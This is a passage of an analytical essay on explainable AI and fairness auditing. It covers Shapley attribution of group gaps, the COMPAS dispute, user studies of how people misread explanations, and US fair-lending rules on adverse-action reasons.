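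People can also deliberately manipulate explanations to hide bias, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) document in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Attributing the gap itself

Begley and colleagues' own solution is to explain the gap instead of individual predictions. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability, let $a$ be 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and let $p(a)$ be each group's share of the population. They apply the Shapley rule to

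$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

and average the results over everyone. Dividing by $p(a)$ turns the population average into a sum of two group averages, and the sign subtracts the second from the first. If all the features are unknown, both groups have the same expected prediction and the difference is zero. The shares therefore add up to exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid a=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid a=1].$$

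A developer can suppress the share attributed to sex, but this total falls only if the gap does. In the retrained model, the share for sex fell to zero while the shares for marital status and family relationship rose. An auditor who looked only at sex would miss the problem, but could find it by adding up the shares, which total 0.184. Subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's gives the same figure, so the attribution only adds information about how the gap is divided among features.

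That division is as ambiguous as before. If groups A and B are the same size, the method assigns half the gap to income and half to postcode whether the model requires both advantages or only one, so the bank can't tell from the result which change would help.

The method works with several definitions of fairness, and the choice of definition affects what needs explaining. One definition excludes differences that arise from features considered fair to use. If the bank considers income fair to use, the part of the gap that arises from income no longer counts as unfair and needs no explanation. Whether income is fair to use is a moral and legal question.

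Begley and colleagues also compare each feature's contribution to unfairness with its contribution to accuracy. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature in their original model, but also contributed heavily to the gap. A developer can see from this where a trade-off is likely, but measuring it took further experiments, in which reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method.

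### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed dividing a gap by causal route instead of by feature. A direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the decision. An indirect effect passes through something the attribute influences. A spurious effect comes from a common cause of the attribute and the decision.

Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points for members of religious group A and 40 points for a favourable postcode. In group A, 80% of people live in such postcodes, compared with 30% in group B. The gap in average scores is $10 + 40 \times (0.8-0.3) = 30$ points.

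| Effect | Route in the causal graph | What one has to know | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Religion → score | The lender's formula | 10 |
| Indirect | Religion → postcode → score | That religion affects where people live | 20 or fewer |
| Spurious | Religion ← region of upbringing → postcode → score | That upbringing affects both | The rest of the 20 |

If landlords turn away members of group B, some of the 20 points are an indirect effect of religion. If people who grew up in certain regions are more likely both to belong to group B and to live in unfavourable postcodes, some of the 20 points are spurious. A table of religions, postcodes and scores could look the same in both cases. With records of where people grew up, the lender could compare people from the same region, but this would help only if there were no other common causes. In non-linear models, the size of each effect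 can also depend on which group the comparison starts from, as in the approval example.

The distinction matters for policy because some definitions of fairness allow some routes and forbid others. Popoola and Sheppard argue that causal assumptions are also needed to establish whether a model reasons the same way about different groups, and that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying this. That seems right if an auditor has only an explanation and past decisions. But an auditor who can run the model can at least measure the direct effect by changing the protected attribute and keeping the other inputs fixed.

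### Planted signals and audits that depend on retraining

Researchers can plant a bias in a model to test whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues trained image models in 2022 to rely on artificial signals. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially a signal such as a blurred background. This makes sense for saliency maps, because a blur isn't in one place that a map could highlight. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal it did not use. An auditor who suspects a specific proxy is in a better position than one who relies on an explanation to reveal an unknown one.

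Even a known proxy can be hard to audit if the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* applies its general theorem, about feature rankings across retrained models, to audits. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race, income is not, and the two are correlated and about equally important. The paper concludes that if an auditor explains one model and flags postcode whenever it outranks income, the result is a coin flip. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half the time.

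The stated conditions are too weak for that conclusion because they require only that the difference in importance between the two features be too small to be statistically significant in a single model. Postcode could really be more important by one standard deviation of the variation between models, and that difference would not be significant. If the variation is normally distributed, postcode would then rank higher in 84% of models, and two audits would disagree about which feature ranks higher 27% of the time.

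The randomness in this result also comes from training rather than auditing. Two auditors who compute exact attributions for the same model with the same baseline will agree. In the paper's example, postcode drops from third place to eighth after retraining, and the paper says that the audit conclusion therefore depends on the random seed rather than on how much the model actually relies on postcode. But the second model may rely less on postcode, in which case both audits are correct. The paper's remedy, averaging over many models, suits an audit of the bank's training process but not an audit of past refusals.

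### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts re-arrest, was biased against black defendants. The article used two kinds of evidence, and critics of one kind have sometimes seemed to refute both.

The first kind was a count of COMPAS's errors in Broward County, Florida, reported in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Readers can check these figures without knowing how COMPAS works.

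They don't identify a cause, however. The first error rate can be written as

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{people not re-arrested}} = \frac{\text{people re-arrested}}{\text{people not re-arrested}} \times \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{people re-arrested}} \times \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{correct alarms}}.$$

The false alarm rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In ProPublica's counts, the three factors on the right differ by ratios of 1.63, 1.38 and 0.85, which multiply to 1.91. Black defendants had higher odds of re-arrest, and COMPAS flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were later re-arrested than of the white defendants who were. The first ratio, for the odds of re-arrest, may partly reflect policing, and the other two depend on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as alarms, the false alarm rate for black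 defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

The second kind of evidence was a regression, a simple model that ProPublica fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. It used race, age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and whether a new arrest followed to predict whether someone would get a medium or high score. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for the other factors. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. If he has five prior offences, the same coefficients give chances of 45% and 57%, a relative increase of about 26%.

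The news story described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race". Rudin objected that the regression was only an imitation of COMPAS. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, the imitation could use race even if COMPAS does not. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had already complained of "misspecified regression models", among other errors, in its *Response to ProPublica*.

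*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) explains how this could happen. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). If black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants within a band, the regression may count an effect of age as an effect of race. A preprint (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) wrongly described the regression as linear in age.

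To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores usually belonged to people with no criminal history, so age should account for most of the differences between them. The lowest scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.033 up to 50, and 0.021 after that, rather than at the constant rate implied by the formula in the company's guide. On this curve, a 30-year-old scores about 0.24 points higher than an otherwise identical 35-year-old, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age band. If one racial group in the band were all 30 and the other all 35, the regression would show a racial difference even if the score ignored race.

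Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, replied in 2020 that the guide's formula was a "clearly informal description" and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that they were right about age. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have come partly from using the wrong variable.

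ProPublica had answered the company's criticism in its 2016 *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which describes the regression's aim as identifying "a possible relationship" between race and high scores after controlling for other variables. This claim is much weaker than saying the regression isolated the effect of race, and the regression supports it better. However, the coarse age bands still leave the size of the relationship in doubt.

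Rudin and colleagues have not shown, and do not claim to have shown, that COMPAS is free of racial bias. They hypothesise that it depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and acknowledge that outsiders can't verify this. They report that adding race did not improve their predictions of the scores, but it reduced the typical error by about 2% to 3% in all eight of their comparisons. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. One question on the form asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could easily act as a proxy for race. Fisher and colleagues' results are consistent with this uncertainty, since they found that some good imitations of COMPAS rely on race and sex and others hardly do.

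Jain and colleagues repeated ProPublica's inference with newer tools. They trained boosted decision trees to imitate COMPAS and found that race had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a randomly shuffled version of race. They took this as evidence that COMPAS discriminates. But those SHAP values describe the trees, which had the same limited set of features as earlier imitations, so better attributions of an imitation can't resolve the dispute. Access to COMPAS itself would show whether it uses race or an obvious proxy, but the error rates would still need a separate explanation.

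### From an explanation to a test

None of this makes explanations useless to an auditor. They can suggest where to look, provided that a direct test follows.

| What the explanation shows | What the auditor might suspect | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending dominates a health score | The target measures access to care | Compare how ill patients with the same score are, by race |
| Sinusitis raises the predicted risk of stroke | The model measures use of health care | Compare errors for people who rarely see a doctor and people who often do |
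| Postcode ranks above income | Postcode is acting as a proxy for race | Retrain without postcode and measure the gap again |
| Race has no share | Other inputs carry the same information | Compare approval and error rates between groups |

Some of these tests need little data. In the health-cost case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets.

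A single test can also mislead. In the example with two conditions, removing only postcode from the model leaves the whole gap in place, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that postcode played no role. Removing only income gives the same result. Only removing both shows that the two conditions together produced the gap.

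## How people read explanations: experiments and interviews

An auditor can follow up an explanation by testing the model. Most people who receive explanations can't, so their conclusions depend on how they read a sentence or a chart. Suppose the bank's applicant reads that she would have passed with an income of £40,000. She might conclude that income matters more to the model than debt, which is an error about the model because a counterfactual doesn't rank features. She might also conclude that higher incomes make people repay, which is an error about the world. An experiment on one of these errors reveals little about the other.

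### Advice based on a counterfactual

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations of an AI system's predictions mislead people about causes in the world. They randomly divided 93 people in the UK and Ireland into three groups and asked them to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The control group read nothing about AI. The prediction group read that an AI system used several factors to predict salaries and had predicted less than £30,000 for Tom. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

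Participants rated nine factors. Education and the choice between the public and private sector plausibly affect salary. An office plant or a smart watch probably doesn't. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the first rating to measure perceived predictive value and the second to measure causal belief.

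The explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and those two groups hardly differed (p = 0.74). Both AI groups rated the factors' predictive value higher than the control group did, but the counterfactuals made no significant further difference (p = 0.36). So people who read the counterfactuals were more willing to act on a factor than the other AI group, but did not think it predicted salary much better. The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for education and sector, which people already recommended strongly, leaving little room for an increase.

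A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and gave half the participants a warning note. In the explanation group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. This note lowered recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of the prediction groups.

However, the note didn't lower recommendations to the level of people who had never heard of the AI. In the comparison table in Tešić and Hahn's preprint, people who saw both the counterfactuals and the note still gave stronger recommendations than either control group (p = 0.002 or less). This time, knowing that an AI system used the factors had also raised recommendations, and the note removed only the additional increase from the counterfactuals.

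#### How strong the evidence is

Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small, with $\eta^2 = 0.03$. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the groups account for. For a test of this type with statistic $H$, $k$ groups and $n$ observations, the usual formula is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{H-k+1}{n-k} = \frac{27-3+1}{837-3} \approx 0.03.$$

The reported value of 0.03 requires $n = 837$, which is 93 people times nine factors. With $n = 93$ it would be 0.28. The test therefore seems to have treated nine ratings from one person as nine independent observations. Someone who rates office plants highly may well rate smart watches highly too, so the p-values are probably too small. But the 0.03 may also understate the effect, because much of the variation comes from differences between the factors (for example, a degree is better advice than a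 penthouse). The second experiment found the same pattern, and this agreement is more convincing than either experiment's p-value. However, the preprint's table gives only p = 0.02 for the second experiment's difference between the prediction and explanation groups without the note.

Advice is also an imperfect measure of causal belief, since someone might recommend an office plant only because it is cheap and harmless. Participants might also have taken the counterfactuals as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, and the note as a hint in the opposite direction.

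The experiments covered only salaries, and Tešić and Hahn made up the explanations rather than taking them from a real model. In their scenario, any one of nine changes would have been enough to change the prediction, which is unlikely for a real salary model. They expect the effect to be at least as large in subjects people know less about, and perhaps smaller when a counterfactual combines several factors, but they didn't test either expectation.

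### Clear explanations that people over-read

Errors about the model are easier to score, because the researcher knows what each explanation contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four explanations of models that predicted disease. The models were all logistic regressions or decision trees, which are simple enough to explain without approximation, so any errors came from the reading and not from the explanations. Participants judged two statements about each explanation, one that could be settled from the explanation and one for which the right answer was that it could not be inferred.

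| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on what it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the prediction changes with two features | 85% | How important those two features are |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | How a feature affected this patient's prediction |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the prediction | 53% | How important the listed features are |
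| Model architecture | The whole model | 50% | The impact of particular features |

Participants did worse on the open statements. Only 39% recognised what the counterfactual explanation left open, and significantly fewer did so for each of the other three explanations. For feature importance and model architecture, participants who wrongly thought the explanation gave an answer were also more confident than those who saw that it didn't.

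The study by Xuan, Small and colleagues gives weaker evidence than its title suggests for their conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them. People understood decision surfaces and feature importance better than counterfactuals, and over-read them more. But the description of the whole model was the least understood of the four explanations, and in the main statistical analysis people over-read it about as much as the two they understood best. The test statements also differed between explanations, and some may have been harder than others.

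People who understood well what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left open (p = 0.10). So a company that tests whether its customers can read a chart still doesn't know whether they will read too much into it.

### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first interviewed nine people about how they reach such conclusions. None had formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. The participants looked at a neural network's decision about "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit and scored 31. The interviewers showed them SHAP values, a counterfactual and a set of response curves, one after the other. A response curve plots how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

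Participants answered the same four questions for each explanation, although no single explanation contains the answers to all four. They had to say which three features had the biggest impact, whether a particular feature's current value helped or hurt the score, whether increasing that value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to score 50.

The participants generally read the information shown correctly, but seldom noticed when it didn't contain the answer. Four of the nine took a negative SHAP value to show which way to change the feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this inference can be no better than a guess. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the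 shape or steepness of the curves, and expected the curves to apply to other applicants.

All nine also assumed that they could add up the effects of changing several features, and the researchers did not single this out as an error. The assumption holds only if the features don't interact. In the bank's formula, £10,000 more income adds 60 points for the applicant and £5,000 less debt adds 40, but both changes together add only 90, because extra income counts for less when a person owes less.

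Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct the mistakes. One participant ranked the features from the curves, found that the SHAP values matched that ranking, and took this to confirm that curves show importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. It never pointed out why the first explanation couldn't answer the question, so people kept their original reading of it.

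The researchers then built a chatbot that does point this out, and tested it online with 316 people. Each person studied either SHAP values or response curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them what the explanation can and can't answer whenever a question went beyond it. A third group's chatbot did the same and then supplied another explanation that did answer the question. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

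| Support during practice | Recognised as unanswerable: SHAP values | Recognised as unanswerable: response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that discloses the scope | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, accuracy on the answerable questions also rose by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation, so people had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

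Some of the gain may come from practice. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, and spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The chatbot also drew on a list of misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered much the same ones. It would be useful to test people on misreadings that weren't on the list. No group in the experiment received a second explanation without the disclosure, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from nine interviews.

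People who learned the limits of the SHAP values from the chatbot, without getting a second explanation, rated the values as less detailed than did people who had only the brief note. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings might therefore remove the disclosure, even though it improved understanding. Lipton feared a similar result when explanations are chosen by people's approval.

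All ten questions were about the model, so someone could answer every one correctly and still believe that whatever raises the score makes people better at repaying. The two sets of experiments suggest that a warning probably has to mention the specific mistake. Tešić and Hahn's note, which named the wrong conclusion, had a measurable effect. The brief note in the online study described what the explanation shows, and people who had only that note missed most of the unanswerable questions. Nobody has compared the two kinds of note directly.

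### Data scientists and planted faults

Technical training helps less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, while others used a generalised additive model, which is readable because it adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and also asked about two more general problems.

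| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

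The two problems that most participants noticed are ones an experienced data scientist could suspect without a chart. Most missed the faults in the data, some of which were visible in the charts. For example, the false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant saw the spike, was "not sure why" it was there, and decided that it made sense. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

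Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented, and more than half didn't understand them at all. Some participants received charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less confident in the explanations, no more likely to express suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

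People read the readable model's charts more accurately than SHAP charts, which somewhat supports Rudin's advice. The models and chart designs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Participants with more machine-learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

The results show that people can miss obvious faults while using an explanation tool, but not that the tool made them miss more, because neither study had a group that worked without one. Still, participants sometimes used a chart to explain away a suspicion, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study similarly chose between conflicting explanations partly by intuition.

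### Clinicians and a biased model

A larger experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include a comparison group. The researchers gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, the participants came from 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

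Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Source of the predictions | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave the clinicians a chance to spot the bias, but most of the harm remained.

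JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) concludes that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little too strong. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have been slightly harmful or could have recovered more than half of the loss. It is safer to conclude that a hospital shouldn't count on such images to protect patients from a biased model.

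Other medical experiments have produced mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The second increase was not significant, and practice may account for some of it because the three conditions came one after another.

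*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with it more often would improve their accuracy. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and an explanation raises agreement with the AI from 70% to 80% whether or not the AI is right. Accuracy then rises by ten percentage points if the AI is always right, but stays at 50% if the AI is right half the time. An experiment needs to include some wrong advice to show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice or just makes them more likely to follow it.

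### Showing uncertainty

One remedy for sampling error in attributions is to show it. The applicant's letter could list income at −100 points, give or take 4. The 4 describes the error in computing the attribution, but she might mistake it for the uncertainty in her score, or in how much a pay rise would improve that score.

Even experienced users can misread the uncertainty shown with an explanation. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that shows how features combine to affect a prediction, and marks the uncertainty on the plot. The participants all had a lot of machine-learning experience, but the uncertainty display confused them at first, and one thought it referred to the model's prediction. They all understood it eventually, but they had researchers there to ask. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), most participants without an AI background weren't comfortable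 with the explanations or the numerical measures.

Other recent studies show people the uncertainty of predictions rather than of explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with its uncertainty (p = 0.011). Adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly change their confidence. Earlier research had found that prediction intervals made people more confident, so the effect may depend on the users and the design. Lower confidence is appropriate when the forecast really is uncertain.

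*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested five medical experts on images of blood cells. The experts saw the model's uncertainty scores but agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In half of the wrong cases the score was low, so it gave them no reason for doubt. The experts also saw explanations of the uncertainty. In four instances that the paper examines, an explanation raised an expert's confidence, and each time the expert said it was because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. These results are only suggestive because the study had five participants.

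A counterfactual can also give a range of inputs that would lead to a given result, such as any income from £40,000 to £50,000, instead of a single figure. Such a range is not an error bar. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI system significantly more when they saw ranges than when they saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect, and the effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

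These studies don't show whether error bars on an attribution change what people conclude from it. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same attribution with and without an interval, then ask which feature matters most and what the applicant should do. An interval might well stop people from ranking two nearly tied features. It seems less likely to stop them from reading the attribution as causal, and a narrow interval could even encourage that reading by making the number look like a measured effect.

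### From experiments to real decisions

Tom is fictional, and the participants who advised him to rent a penthouse didn't have to pay for it. A person spending her own money might think harder about whether the advice makes sense, or she might be desperate enough to try anything a lender's letter mentions. An experiment without consequences can't show which is more common.

Studies also differ from practice in the time and information available. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* lists a rush to finish the questionnaire among its limitations, since some professionals would need a lot of time to understand a model. It also notes that written cases leave out what a clinician would notice at the bedside, such as changes in a patient's skin. Someone who uses a tool every day might learn its weaknesses, or might stop looking at the explanations.

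Researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points when the model was sound and lowered it by 9.1 when it was biased. If a share $q$ of a hospital's predictions were biased in this way, the average change would be

$$4.4(1-q) - 9.1q,$$

which is positive as long as $q$ is below about a third. For predictions without explanations, the limit is about a fifth. Both limits are rough, because the estimates behind them are uncertain, and the experiment can't reveal what $q$ is in any real hospital.

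*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment on real cases at a public employment agency in a European country, where counsellors judge each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment. At six job centres, counsellors saw an algorithm's assessment, accepted or changed it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values.

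The researchers used the counsellors' own assessments to estimate which seven features influenced them most, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They compared cases where at least four of these features appeared among the six largest SHAP values with cases where none did. This match raised confidence by 0.28 points more at centres that displayed the SHAP values than at centres that didn't. The difference shrank to 0.03 when the comparison cases had up to two matching features instead of none.

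Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, and argue that people easily mistake an explanation of the algorithm for a process in the real world. If SHAP lists "over 56" as a reason for high risk, a counsellor who already believes that age keeps people out of work may take this as evidence. The experiment fits this account but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't ask the counsellors what they thought caused unemployment. They also assigned whole centres to the two conditions, and there were only six centres, so some of the difference could come from the centres themselves. Wan and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, because the effect grew with the degree of overlap.

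The study measured confidence, not accuracy, so counsellors with SHAP may have made better, worse or equally accurate assessments. To find out, the agency could check who was still out of work after twelve months. That check would be imperfect if counsellors gave extra help to the people they rated as high risk. If the help worked, a correct warning would look like a mistake, much as aggressive treatment made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records.

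## Explanations in lending, medicine, research and law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to indicate the principal reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, and can't leave out a principal one. This applies even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

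The lender therefore has to make a claim about the model in the notice, though not a very informative one. If income was a principal factor in the bank's refusal, "income" would be enough as a reason, without a direction or an amount. The lender doesn't have to claim anything about the world, such as that low incomes or old cars make people default.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods of choosing the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors where she falls furthest short. One method uses the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two baselines can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for two factors and passes anyone with 325.

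| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 120 | 150 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 160 | 170 |
| Average of all applicants | 170 | 220 |

The applicant is 40 points short on income and 20 on payment history when compared with people who barely passed, but 50 and 70 points short when compared with everyone. The main reason changes from income to payment history, and both answers are lawful. A lender with two factors can list both, but according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so with thirty factors the two methods could produce different lists.

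When a score is a sum of separate points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. The bank's formula from earlier is harder to explain this way because the points that income adds depend on debt, so someone must choose a rule for dividing the total before any points can be assigned to income. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of one of its two examples, but it does not specify how to judge similarity when factors interact.

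### The withdrawn warning about approximations

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the law doesn't permit lenders to use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

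The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gave general reasons for it, mainly a new policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reads the notice as not questioning the content of any of the documents. That reading is a little generous, since the CFPB said many of them contained interpretations inconsistent with the law, though it didn't list the circular as an example.

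The Act and Regulation B still apply, and the commentary still requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered. A lender can therefore still break the rules if its software identifies the wrong factors. However, the explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc approximations is gone, and the agency has said it will enforce less.

According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the agency removed the "effects test" for discrimination from the regulation as of 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking lending rule could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group much more than others without sufficient business need. Checking for this requires comparing outcomes between groups, but doesn't require explanations. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,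 reports that two organisations challenged the change in court in October. Statements of reasons are a poor substitute for the test, because a lender could accurately give "postcode" as the reason to thousands of applicants and none of them could see a pattern.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. A customer can then find a wrong entry even if no attribution ranks it highly. But if there are 300 entries and all are correct, she still won't know which ones mattered.

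NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) covers a complaint by the campaign group Better Markets that a federal bank regulator's AI framework ignores the risks of refusing applicants without clear reasons. The group is warning of possible harm rather than documenting cases of it.

### Do the tools find the right factors?

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes how the American nonprofit and the Stanford professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested explanation tools from seven companies, plus several open-source ones, on four models for credit-card applications. The models ranged from a logistic regression with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre were among the funders.

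Nobody had a complete, correct explanation of the complex models to check the tools against, so the researchers changed the features that a tool had named and measured how much the predicted risk of default moved. They repeated this with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the named ones. For the best tools, changing the named features had a larger effect than changing the others. For the worst, changing the named features sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction, and had less effect than changing other features. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models. Many, but not all, tools based on SHAP did well.

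This is good evidence that some tools produce true claims about credit models, but it doesn't quite show that they meet the legal standard. In a model with several hundred features, a tool that named the fifth to eighth most influential features would easily beat a random choice, but it would omit the top four.

The tools also gave conflicting explanations of complex models, partly because so many features were correlated. The explanations agreed much more when the researchers grouped related features, such as combining payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late into "delinquency". Many lenders already group features in their letters, and these results are a better reason to do so than readability. But "delinquency" is less useful than a specific late payment to someone looking for a mistake in her file.

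More detail isn't always better either. FinRegLab imagines a model in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. If the letter mentioned both factors, the customer might hurry to pay down her mortgage and miss payments on other loans.

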